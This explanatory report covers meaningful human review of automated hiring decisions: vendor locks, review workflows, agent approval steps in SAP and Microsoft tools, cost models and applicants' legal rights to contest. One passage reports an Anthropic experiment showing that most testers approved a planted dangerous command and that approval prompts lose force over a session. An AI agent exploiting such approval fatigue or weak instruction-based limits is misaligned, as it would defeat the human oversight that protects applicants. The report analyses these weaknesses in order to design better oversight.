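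In its latest filings, dated 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions on race, sex, age and disability, and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, that customers' recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence that the AI scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has found that the software discriminated or that Workday is liable.

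Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This shows that people can be rejected many times without the AI. But it is weak evidence that the AI made no difference, because most applications fail anyway and a tool could lower someone's odds without changing the typical result.

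The case also raises doubt about whether an override protects the vendor. In agency law, someone is an agent only if the other party has a right to control them. Chang argues that employers have this right because they can switch off or reconfigure features, audit the outputs, override individual results and end the contract. On this argument, the override helps make the vendor an agent, even if employers rarely use it. Workday argues from much the same facts that it is not an agent, because customers that control the features and make the decisions have not delegated anything.

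Each side may be right about some employers. An employer whose recruiters read every file still makes the decision, while one that lets software send rejections without human review has delegated it. These differences would help Workday resist a single case on behalf of millions of applicants, but they wouldn't disprove the agency theory for the employers that did delegate. An override button alone is unlikely to be much of a defence for a vendor. Records of recruiters using it would be more persuasive.

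### What the vendor can lock and what it can't

A vendor has more influence over its customers' behaviour than a clause making them solely responsible implies. It can ship the hiring feature with "send automatically" off by default, let only an administrator change the setting, or leave the setting out. If a customer turns it on, the product can display a warning about the legal duties that follow and record who made the change.

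| What intervention needs | What the vendor can enforce | What only the customer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer | Hold each refusal until a named person decides | A recruiter who knows the job, and enough colleagues to share the work |
| Authority | Make a reversal take effect without a second approval | A manager who accepts reversals |
| Information | Show the full application beside the score | Facts outside the software, such as the answer to a phone call |
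| Time | Block the confirmation of unopened files | Realistic quotas and paid hours |
| A step that stays on | Lock the default and log any change | A decision not to work around it |

An employer will try to get around the vendor's locks if it has too few staff to review every decision. With two recruiters and 600 proposed rejections a day, for example, it could download the scores into a spreadsheet and send the rejections from its ordinary email program, where the vendor's locks and logs have no effect. A vendor that is serious about the requirement should therefore check the export function as well as the review screen, and ask about staffing before it sells the feature.

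The vendor could use logs to detect human review that is only nominal, for example when a recruiter confirms hundreds of rejections within minutes. But the logs concern the customer's staff and applicants, so the vendor normally needs the customer's permission to look at them. It can ask for that permission in the contract, along with the right to suspend automatic sending if nobody is opening the files.

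## How the intervention step is built into software

A person can intervene in an automated decision only if the software proposes an outcome and carries it out in separate steps. In the hiring feature, the model stores "reject" as a proposal, and separate code sends the refusal email later. If the same code scores the applicant and sends the email, a recruiter has no chance to intervene, even if her screen has a button for it.

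### From proposal to decision

Each case passes through a series of states between the proposal and the email. For each state, the product team has to decide which data enters and who may act, and identify what could go wrong.

| State | Data that enters | Who may act | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Application, outcome, reasons, confidence score, model version | The software | It doesn't save the data it used |
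| Held | Deadline, reason for the review | A supervisor, who can move the case up the queue | Another system sends the refusal anyway |
| Assigned | Reviewer's name, time | That reviewer | Two people open the case, or nobody does |
| Reviewed | Her answer and her reason | The same reviewer | The applicant adds a document while she is reading |
| Confirmed, changed or returned | Final outcome, or a list of missing facts | The same reviewer, or a second one for serious cases | A returned case never comes back |
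| Put into effect | Final outcome, name of the person who decided | The software | It sends the old outcome, or sends two |
| Logged | All of the above, with times | Auditors, who can read but not edit | The log omits what the reviewer saw |

A reviewer returns a case when she can't decide it yet, for instance because a page of a certificate is missing. The case then goes back to "held" until someone supplies the page. Without this option she has to guess, and confirming is usually quicker.

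Although logging comes last in the table, the software should write an entry at every step. If it sends a refusal and crashes before recording anything, nobody can later work out who decided. In outline, the code looks like this:

```
when the model proposes an outcome:
    save the outcome, reasons, input data and model version
    if review_required(case):
        state = HELD
    else:
        put_into_effect(case, outcome, "software")

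when a reviewer answers:
    refuse if the case is not assigned to her
    refuse if the file has changed since she opened it
    CONFIRM:  put_into_effect(case, outcome, reviewer)
    CHANGE:   put_into_effect(case, new_outcome, reviewer)
    RETURN:   ask for the missing facts; state = HELD

when the deadline passes:
    alert the supervisor and assign another reviewer
    state stays HELD

put_into_effect(case, result, decider):
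    refuse if the stop control is on
    refuse if someone has already decided the case
    log the result, the decider and what she saw
    send the result once
```

The check for cases that someone has already decided guards against the kind of fault SAP describes in a support note. In one of SAP's inboxes, the "Approve" and "Reject" buttons stayed clickable after a user had completed an approval task. With the same fault in a hiring product, a recruiter who reopened a finished case could send a second, contradictory answer unless another check stopped it. Greying out the buttons fixes the screen, but it is safer to put the check in the code that sends the result.

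SAP Build Process Automation, which SAP's customers use to build workflows, supplies many of these parts ready-made. Its approval step sends a form to someone's inbox and pauses the process until that person answers. According to an SAP tutorial, a task can go to several people, one of whom claims it, and a form can have up to ten buttons, each leading down a different path. A team can therefore add "return" to the usual two buttons. Other programs can also approve tasks through an API. This helps connect systems, but it means a short script could approve 600 rejections overnight, and the log would show 600 completed tasks. For decisions about people, the vendor should accept an answer only from a person who has signed in.

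AI can also choose the reviewer. SAP says that AI in SAP Build can route approval tasks based on their value, urgency and past outcomes. Using past outcomes is risky in hiring, because the software might learn to send files to whichever recruiter confirms fastest.

### When nobody answers in time

If a deadline passes while a case is still in the queue, the software can keep holding the case or let the automated outcome take effect. Suppose an employer's software proposes 600 rejections a day, and its two reviewers can each read 60 files a day. That leaves 480 rejections unread every day. Holding them makes the backlog grow. If the software sends them instead and 5% are wrong, about 24 applicants a day are wrongly rejected without human review. The employer is then making 480 solely automated decisions a day, even though it appears to have a review process.

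Letting outcomes through also weakens the employer's reason to hire more reviewers, because the backlog clears every night instead of growing until it is hard to ignore.

Holding a case for review can also do harm. If the employer fills the post on Friday, an applicant whose file waits until Monday loses the job without any decision. The review deadline should therefore fall well before the post closes, and a missed deadline should bring in another reviewer or postpone the closing date. Waiting is sometimes more dangerous than acting first, so a bank that suspects a card is stolen should block it at once and have a person review the block within the hour.

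A sensible default is whichever outcome is easier to undo for the affected person, such as holding a job refusal or continuing a welfare payment that is due for renewal until someone has reviewed the case.

Standard workflow tools don't necessarily act on a missed review deadline. SAP Build marks the task as overdue in the inbox, according to SAP, but gaurang_gujar, a contributor to SAP's community forum, explains that it has no other default handling. The builder has to add timers, such as one that sends a reminder after five days and another that passes the case to a manager after ten. If a timer uses the "skip to next step" option, the workflow continues along the first branch, which is the approval branch. The suggested workaround is to store the manager's answer in a variable and have the workflow check it, although the variable starts out as "approved". In a workflow where "approve"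 means approving a rejection, every missed deadline would lead to a refusal if the builder forgot that check.

### The review screen

The screen should open with the application, including any attachments, next to the data the software extracted from it. A recruiter who sees "degree: none" beside a scan of a Romanian diploma can quickly spot the error. She also needs a way to correct the entry, which *Meaningful Human Intervention* lists as an interface consideration. If she can only reverse the result, the wrong data stays in the system and may count against the applicant next time. The EDPS would also have the screen mask sensitive data the reviewer doesn't need, such as a date of birth or a photograph.

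Reasons should be specific enough to check. A recruiter can't verify "low match with role", but she can check "no forklift certificate found" against the attachments. Reasons can also mislead her. The EDPS cites an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple, easily understood explanations. A link from each reason to the passage it relies on would let the recruiter check the evidence as well as the argument.

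A bare score of 0.5 is a poor way to show uncertainty, because it means little to someone who doesn't know how it compares with other scores. "Reviewers changed 8 of the last 100 results with a score like this" is more useful, provided that those reviewers did their job. Showing a score in red can make it look like a verdict. The order of the list can also affect the people on it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* warns that if a list sorts people by town, someone from Amsterdam may be likelier to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer. Sorting by score is arguably worse, because the recruiter would start with the applicants whom the software rates lowest and might carry that impression through the rest of the list.

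The recruiter could record her own view before seeing the software's proposal. If the two match, the case is closed. If they don't, she reads the software's reasons and makes a final decision, and the log keeps both of her answers. The EDPS recommends considering this for work that isn't urgent, and notes that some radiologists already work this way. It takes longer, but the employer learns how often its recruiters independently agree with the software, which a record of confirmations can't show.

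In the hiring example, if the queue contains only proposed rejections, the recruiter knows the software's decision before she opens a file. *Meaningful Human Intervention* also suggests mixing in random applicants whom the software passed, which would help a little. With 60 of them added to the 600 proposed rejections, she could still guess "reject" for every file and match the software 91% of the time. Making that guess no better than chance would take 600 extra files a day, doubling the work. An employer that can't take on that much extra work could use the method for part of the queue, mainly to find out how independent its reviewers are.

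Confirming and changing a result should take the same number of clicks and the same amount of writing. If confirming takes one click, but reversing opens a second screen and requires a written justification that takes two minutes, a recruiter with 60 files to read has a reason to confirm. Reversals need documentation, which is the usual argument for the extra screen, but confirmations need it too. The product could ask for a short reason either way, with no option selected in advance. Making the two buttons the same size and colour would also help.

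### Permissions, reversals and the stop control

Recruiters need permission to change outcomes, and administrators need permission to change settings. No one should have both permissions, because a recruiter with too many files could adjust the review threshold to shrink her own queue.

Software agents make it harder to ensure that a person makes the decision. SAPinsider reports that Joule agents, which carry out multi-step tasks in SAP's products, operate within the permissions of the user they work for, and that SAP separates permission to read data from permission to change it. An agent working for a recruiter therefore can't open files that she can't open, but it may be able to reject applicants itself because she is allowed to. To prevent this, a vendor needs separate permissions for proposing a rejection and issuing one, and should never give an agent permission to issue one.

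For decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, the EDPS checklist calls for more than one reviewer and a documented way to break ties. When two recruiters review an application in sequence, the second sees the first one's answer and may simply accept it, as she might accept the software's. In a parallel review, neither recruiter knows what the other decided, which makes the check more independent but requires both to read every file in full. The easiest tie-breaker in hiring is to let the applicant through to the next round whenever the two disagree.

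Reversing a decision requires changing the recorded outcome, for example from "rejected" to "interview", and correcting the actions that followed from it. After a rejection, the hiring feature may have emailed the applicant, closed her account on the careers site, released her interview slot and told a recruitment agency that she had been rejected. Each action needs its own correction, except those that can't be undone, such as an email she has already read. The software should keep a list of everything it sent out about a case. On SAP's community site, Abhishek_Pant01 recommends giving every major transaction a unique ID so that teams can trace it across systems. With such an ID, a recruiter who reverses a rejection could start all the corrections at once and see which ones failed.

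A product that updates its own records first and sends any email last, after a delay of perhaps a day, gives people a chance to catch a mistake while it is still easy to fix. When someone reverses a decision, the correction should also reach the data that the vendor uses to retrain the model, or the next version will be trained on the mistake.

A stop control halts the whole process when the fault seems to lie in the system rather than in one file, for instance when the software keeps misreading foreign diplomas. The EDPS checklist calls the authority to halt the system "stop-the-line", a term from factory work, and says that exercising that authority must not lead to reprisals. The pseudocode checks the stop control immediately before sending. If it checked only when the model makes its proposals, rejections already in the outgoing queue would still go out.

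Any reviewer should be able to stop the feature, but restarting it should require a supervisor and a recorded cause. Applications that arrive while it is stopped still need an answer, so the employer must be able to process them by hand.

### Which cases a person reviews

A team can have people review every case, every adverse case, those with low confidence scores, or a random sample. The table applies each method to the hiring example, assuming that 120 of the 600 proposed rejections have low confidence scores and that each file takes six minutes to review. That is one minute more than in the earlier calculation, to leave time for recording a reason.

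| Cases reviewed | Files a day | Hours a day | Wrong rejections that reach a reviewer, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 2,000 | 200 | 30 |
| Every proposed rejection | 600 | 60 | 30 |
| Low-confidence rejections | 120 | 12 | 6 if the scores are useless, up to 30 if they are excellent |
| A random tenth of the rejections | 60 | 6 | About 3 |

Reviewing every case takes more than three times as much work as reviewing every rejection and finds no more wrong rejections. The extra 1,400 files go to a recruiter anyway. Reviewing all adverse cases focuses the work on people who stand to lose something, but employers tend not to do this. The ICO describes hiring processes in which a manager considers the successful candidate's profile and answers in detail, while another candidate is rejected at the click of a button because of a low score.

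Reviewers find few errors by checking random samples, but the samples show how common errors are, including among decisions the software rated as high confidence. The EDPS notes that these samples normally cover decisions already in effect, and suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or confidence is low.

SAP's payment-matching product, Cash Application, is an example of routing by confidence. SAP's training material describes two confidence thresholds. If a match reaches the higher one, the software posts it automatically. If it falls between the two, the software proposes the match to an accountant. Below the lower one, the software makes no proposal, and the accountant works out the match. In SAP's example, the software posts automatically only at 100% confidence.

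Besides using the score, the product checks that the invoices are still open and that the match satisfies all the other clearing rules before it clears a payment automatically, according to SAP. SAP's *Providing Data to BTP to Generate Additional Proposals* describes a version for contract accounting in which accountants can't edit a case while the model is working on it. A further check can lower the rating of a very certain match that contains an error, so that it goes to a person instead. If the model returns nothing, the software releases the case for manual work.

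A hiring feature could use the same kind of check, lowering the confidence rating whenever an application has an attachment that the model couldn't read or two documents give different dates. This matters because software often fails to detect cases it can't handle. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases by itself, since even one that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers have built in a handover. Fixed rules are another safeguard. In SAP's *Monitoring business process*, a training exercise, an order for more than ten items needs a person's approval. An employer could similarly send every application with a foreign qualification to a recruiter, whatever the score.

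### When a review is worth its cost

Where the law leaves the choice open, an employer can compare what a review is likely to save with what it costs. It should have a person review a case when

p·c·L > k + (1 − p)·f·M

Here p is the chance that the automated decision is wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer corrects (the catch rate), and L is the loss avoided by each correction. The cost of the review is k, f is the share of correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly changes (the false reversal rate), and M is the loss from each such change. In hiring, M might be the cost of interviewing someone who doesn't meet the criteria.

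Solving for p gives the threshold above which a review pays:

p > (k + f·M) / (c·L + f·M)

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of wrong rejections (c = 0.6) and wrongly reverse 2% of correct ones (f = 0.02). A wrong rejection costs the employer €500 (L), an unnecessary interview €200 (M), and a review €4 (k), which is six minutes of work at €40 an hour. Review is then worthwhile on average if more than (4 + 4) / (300 + 4) = 8/304, or about 2.6%, of the proposed rejections are wrong. For the hiring feature, 5% are wrong. Reviewers would correct 18 of the 30 errors a day and wrongly reverse about 11 of the 570 correct rejections. After paying for the reviewers' time and the extra interviews, the employer would be about €4,300 a day better off.

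The result depends heavily on L and whose loss it includes. An employer with plenty of good applicants may lose very little by rejecting one of them, while the applicant may lose a year's income. If the employer counts only its own loss and sets L at €100, the threshold rises to 12.5% and the feature runs without any review, with no sign in the result that the applicants' interests were left out.

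Reviewing 600 proposed rejections a day at six minutes each takes 60 hours. That requires ten reviewers if each reads files for six hours and spends the rest of the day on breaks, training and difficult cases. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, which in this case would be 60 files. Having two people read every file independently would take 120 hours and 20 reviewers. Even with single review, the employer needs more than ten reviewers on staff to cover holidays and illness.

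At one minute each, the same files take ten hours, which two reviewers can manage. The wage bill falls by €2,000 a day, from €2,400 to €400. But if hurried reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, they correct six instead of 18. Assuming that they wrongly reverse no more rejections than before, the daily benefit then drops from about €4,300 to about €300, a loss that an employer looking only at the wage bill would miss.

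The cost rule works with averages, but data protection law protects each person, so an applicant who has a right to human intervention keeps it even if the decision in her case had only a 1% chance of being wrong. Under the UK's draft guidance, as Slaughter and May summarise it, an organisation that can't confidently identify which of its decisions are significant should apply the safeguards to all of them. The cost rule can still help an employer decide which files should get a second reader or which to review first. It can also guide low-stakes uses, such as matching payments, where the company bears most of the losses itself.

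**Unreliable scores.** The rule also requires a good estimate of p for each case, which software usually derives from the confidence score. This works if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 99% of decisions with 99% confidence are right. Suppose the model reports 99% confidence when it rejects people with foreign diplomas but is wrong about 20% of them. The rule puts p at 1%, below the threshold, so nobody reviews these files. At the true error rate, each review would have been worth about €53 after costs. A stricter threshold doesn't fix this. The employer has to keep reviewing a random sample of confident decisions and compare error rates across groups.

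### Agents that take many linked actions

With an AI agent, it is harder to tell which action is the decision. A recruiter might ask an agent to shortlist 20 applicants for a warehouse job. The agent reads the applications, looks up certificates, scores everyone, marks most of them as rejected and emails them. Products tend to require approval before the email, because sending one is plainly a sensitive action, but by then the agent has already marked them as rejected. The approval should come before the first action after which nobody would consider the applicant again, and that may be the scoring if the recruiter never looks below the top 20.

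SAP's custom Joule agents can call on a person as one of their tools. In SAP's *Leveraging Tools and Model Context Protocol (MCP) for custom Joule agents*, a finance agent drafts a payment for an unusually large invoice, then pauses and asks the department manager to approve it. Builders can also write limits into the agent's instructions, such as requiring it to refer discounts for VIP customers to a sales manager. An instruction is a weaker safeguard than a control enforced by the software, because it works only if the model follows it. In a roadmap entry from September, Microsoft (2026) describes a stricter design for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. The builder can mark individual tools as needing approval, and the agent then has to wait for a person regardless of its instructions. Microsoft listed the feature as still in development.

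SAP's *Leveraging Custom Joule agents for Complex, Multi-step Business Workflows* says human oversight is on by default for critical decisions. It doesn't define "critical", but it lists screening résumés and conducting initial assessments among the uses for such agents. Microsoft is more cautious about Copilot Cowork, its agent for office work. The product's *Application card* advises against uses that could have a consequential effect on someone's access to employment or credit.

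The approval step in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a useful example because Microsoft documents it in detail. Before sending an email, the agent shows the user the full text. For riskier actions, it also shows a risk level. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, the user can allow the action once, allow it and choose "Don't ask again", or cancel it. "Don't ask again" covers similar actions until the end of the conversation. That limit is sensible for meeting invitations but too loose for rejecting job applicants, because a recruiter could let later rejections go out without seeing them.

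According to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*, when a user cancels an action, the agent skips it and carries on with the rest of the request. In a hiring workflow with the same design, a recruiter might cancel a refusal because she disagreed with it, and the agent could still mark the applicant as rejected. For decisions about people, cancelling one step should put the whole case on hold.

Asking for approval of every action produces many prompts, and people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. These figures don't by themselves prove that users stopped reading, since most of the actions were probably harmless and people may reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different one.

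An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and may have cared less than a recruiter would about an applicant. Even so, a drop this large is a good reason not to make a recruiter approve 600 emails one by one.

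Approving a plan is less tiring than approving each action, and it shows the recruiter the criteria, which she can't see from single actions. If the plan includes "reject everyone without a recognised degree", she can object before the agent rejects anyone. But approving a plan, like setting a pass mark, doesn't amount to considering any individual applicant.

For decisions about people, it is better to request approval once per person than once per action. The recruiter first approves the criteria. The agent then combines its findings and proposed actions for each applicant into a single case, which the recruiter decides on the review screen. She still has 600 cases a day, but each requires one decision instead of five or six separate prompts about opening files, updating records and sending emails. The agent must request approval again before departing from the approved criteria.

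Some tools for building agents can't easily pause for human approval of each case yet. Dataiku's *Human approval* explains that a reviewer can edit an action before it runs, which would let a recruiter correct a wrong entry on the spot. But Dataiku's structured agents don't support approvals inside a "For Each" loop, the natural way to program an agent that handles applicants one at a time. A team using such a tool would have to end the loop with a list of proposals and send each one to a separate review queue.

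## How an affected person can contest a decision already made

A review on request happens only if the affected person asks for it, after the decision has taken effect. In the hiring example, a recruiter who reads the files before the refusals go out can protect an applicant who never learns that anything was wrong. Once the refusal has been sent, nobody will look at her file again unless she suspects a mistake, knows that she can object and thinks it worth the trouble. By the time she objects, she may have lost her interview slot or accepted a worse job.

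Many applicants don't know that software made the decision. The ICO's *Key findings*, from its report on recruitment, describes employers that didn't think they were making automated decisions, so they neither told candidates properly nor set up the legal safeguards. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which the ICO considers a good basis. But an applicant who believes a person read her application has little reason to ask whether software misread her diploma. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the evidence came from over 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator. Employers with worse practices may have been less willing to volunteer.

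### What the person can ask for

| Law | What she can find out | What else she can ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22(3) | How the organisation used her data to reach the result | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, a way to contest | Solely automated significant decisions |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing more | High-risk systems only |
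| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information about the particular decision | Representations, human intervention, a way to contest | Solely automated significant decisions |
| California regulations | The outcome and how the business used the software's output | An appeal, if the business offers one instead of an opt-out | Separate exception for hiring |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | The decision and the software's part in it | Correction of her data, human review | Review only where "commercially reasonable" |

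The UK rules are the most detailed on procedure. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance, an organisation must explain the actual outcome, which a general privacy notice can't do. When it gives the decision, it should explain how to object, and it must let the person add information that it missed. It has one month to act on a request, or up to three if the case is complex. The ICO notes that people may use all their rights at once when they challenge a decision, so a product needs only one form. Spot checks don't satisfy this safeguard, because the affected person must be able to start the review.

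Article 86 of the AI Act is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, since it also covers decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. But it entitles the applicant only to an explanation, and she probably can't rely on it until the Act's duties for hiring systems start in December 2027.

According to the National Law Review, a business in California can avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision. An employer that qualifies for the separate exception for hiring decisions may not have to offer rejected applicants an opt-out or an appeal.

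Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act in May 2026. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Under this law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an organisation has 30 days after an adverse decision to tell the affected person what role the software played and what rights they have. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a review by someone who is trained, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". These rights apply whenever the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, so an employer whose recruiters read every file may still have to offer them.

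The new law drops many of the old act's preventive duties, including impact assessments, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. That leaves affected people to find more of the errors themselves. They can't sue if a company ignores their request, because only the attorney general can enforce the law, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out. The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January, which may clarify when a review is "commercially reasonable". Without such rules, an employer with 600 rejections a day could argue that it isn't commercially reasonable to review them.

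### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: a refused phone contract

A person can't contest a decision effectively if she doesn't know the reasons for it. The leading EU judgment on the explanation she is owed is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union issued in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

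CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from telling her more. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found this explanation insufficient, and its decision became final. When CK tried to have the decision enforced, the city of Vienna refused, saying the agency had already met its duty, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

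CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what the agency disclosed. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

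The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much CK was entitled to know. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the mechanism and the result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. It can't use the system's complexity as a reason to refuse. Sending her an algorithm or describing every calculation isn't enough, since most people couldn't use either to challenge a decision. The agency also had to explain why the result it sent CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

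For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A hiring product could tell an applicant, "The software found no degree. With a recognised degree, your application would have gone to a recruiter." An applicant who has a degree would see the mistake at once. This kind of explanation is less helpful when a score depends on 40 small factors, because many changes could have reversed the result and the vendor chooses which one to show.

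The Court ruled that if an organisation believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides what the person may see. The Court therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. Colorado's law is much more lenient, letting companies decide for themselves to withhold trade secrets as long as they tell the person that they have done so.

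An employer that buys hiring software should therefore make sure its contract gives it access to the reasons behind each result. If the vendor keeps those reasons secret, the employer can neither explain a rejection nor give a court the information it needs. The judgment is less helpful on speed. It came more than five years after the Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour. The case then had to go back to Vienna, because the Court of Justice interprets the law but doesn't decide the dispute.

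### SAP's "grounds to challenge"

Before the judgment, SAP's ethics policy already required explanations that give a person "grounds to challenge" a decision. Under the 2023 handbook by Lombana Diaz and Welsch, a system that profiles people or makes automated decisions must also be able to show a person, on request, which "data segment" it put them in and why. This requirement applies from the realisation stage onwards, so a team has to build the explanation into the feature.

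An accurate explanation of a correct decision gives nobody grounds to challenge it, so the sensible reading is that an explanation must tell the person enough to find a mistake if there is one. Reasons specific enough for a recruiter to check will usually let the applicant do this, because she can compare them with what she sent.

SAP requires the explanation only "to the extent possible", which is weaker than the Court's position that complexity is no excuse. The policy also requires compliance with data protection law, so an SAP team selling in the EU can't rely on that phrase. A bigger gap is that the requirement covers only the explanation. In the handbook's example, an engineer passes requests about transparency to the person responsible for the use case, but there is no equivalent route for a request to change the result. DPP-350 can fill that gap if SAP's developers read "allow human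 intervention" as including intervention that the affected person requests.

### One applicant's challenge

Suppose Ana, who has a Romanian degree in logistics, applies for a planning job with the employer in the hiring example. The employer has switched on "send automatically". The software can't read her scanned diploma, records "degree: none" and emails a refusal on Monday morning. Interviews start the following Monday.

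The email tells Ana that software made the decision, that it found no degree, and that she can ask for a person to review it. It also says that if she asks by Wednesday, she will get an answer before the interviews, although she can still ask later. A link opens a form with her case number already filled in. She doesn't have to log in, which matters because the rejection closed her account on the careers site.

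When Ana submits the form on Tuesday, the product confirms receipt and moves her case back to "held". While her case is reviewed, the product can reserve an interview slot and stop the automatic deletion of her file, but it can't suspend the refusal, because that would mean giving her the job. If a decision takes something away, such as a driver's access to an app, the product should restore it during the review unless that would be dangerous.

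Nobody read Ana's file the first time, so any trained recruiter can review it. If a recruiter had confirmed the rejection, the case should go to a colleague, because people find it hard to overturn their own decisions. Neither the UK draft nor Colorado's definition of human review expressly requires a new reviewer. The vendor can still prevent the product from assigning a case to anyone who has already decided it.

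Ana attaches a translation of her diploma. The reviewer opens the original application first and finds that it already included the diploma. The product prompts the reviewer to record whether the first decision was wrong based on the original application or whether new evidence changed the result. Without that record, the employer can't tell a software fault from an incomplete application.

On Thursday, Ana receives an answer saying that the software failed to read her diploma, that a recruiter has reversed the decision, and that her interview is on Monday. If the reviewer had upheld the rejection, the answer should have addressed Ana's point about the diploma and told her where she could complain next. An answer that said only "We have reviewed your application and our decision stands" would not have explained the rejection.

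The product then corrects Ana's record and the outcome in every system that received the original one. The reviewer should also search for other applicants with "degree: none" and an attachment the software couldn't read. Only this search helps people who were wrongly refused for the same reason and never asked about it.

Ana's case takes three days. An employer that used the full month allowed in the UK would probably fill the job before reversing her rejection, and in Colorado she might not even receive the first notice until the job was filled. For hiring, the product should base the review deadline on the interview dates and use the legal limit only as a fallback.

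### How often people appeal and win

Figures on appeals by job applicants are hard to find. The best first-hand data come from American health insurers, which must report appeals to the government. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and they often require approval before they pay for a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses these reports. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

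The data don't show how many of the denials were automated. They also may not apply to hiring, because a patient usually has a doctor who ordered the treatment and wants it approved, while a job applicant is on her own. KFF adds that a successful appeal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, since the first request may have lacked a document.

Success rates also vary widely. Kaiser overturned 51.0% of appealed denials and Centene 95.5%. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands*, KFF found that for 2025, insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the marketplace for individual insurance.

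People who appeal aren't a random sample of those denied, so an 80% success rate on appeal doesn't mean that 80% of all denials were wrong. An applicant who knows that she sent her diploma is much more likely to object than one who knows that she has none. The table shows two employers that each reject 600 applicants a day and whose reviewers always decide correctly.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
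|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections | 30 (5%) | 300 (50%) |
| Wrongly rejected applicants who ask for review | 12 | 12 |
| Rightly rejected applicants who ask for review | 3 | 3 |
| Share of reviews that reverse the decision | 80% | 80% |
| Wrongly rejected applicants who never ask | 18 | 288 |

Both employers receive 15 requests and reverse 12 decisions a day, although the second makes ten times as many mistakes. Perhaps the link to the form is hard to find in its refusal emails.

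The Medicare Advantage figures leave just as much uncertainty about how many denials would be overturned if all were appealed. People appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, or about 9.3% of all denials. Nobody knows how the other 88.5% would have fared, so the total could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%.

A high reversal rate is a warning sign, and the ICO wants organisations to investigate when reviewers regularly change contested decisions. A low number of appeals is much weaker evidence that the decisions are sound, because an employer can reduce it by making the appeal process harder to find. Handling 15 appeals a day at 20 minutes each takes five hours, compared with 60 hours to review all 600 rejections beforehand, but much of that saving comes from wrongly rejected people who never appeal. To estimate how many there are, an employer has to review a random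 sample of the uncontested rejections.

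## Whether human reviewers catch wrong decisions

Human reviewers catch some wrong decisions, but studies have not found a single catch rate that a vendor could assume for its product. In some experiments people copy the software's biases almost exactly, and in others they ignore good advice.

Automation bias lowers the catch rate because the reviewer relies too much on the software and confirms results that she should have changed. Psychologists divide these mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, she follows a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, such as a diploma attached to a file marked "degree: none". In an error of omission, she misses a problem, such as a forged certificate, because the software didn't flag it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises the false reversal rate because the reviewer changes results that were right.

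Some reliance on software is reasonable, since even a perfect recruiter would confirm most of the proposed rejections in the hiring example. But as a recruiter learns that checking rarely changes anything, she finds it harder to stay alert for the few rejections that are wrong.

### People who copied biased recommendations

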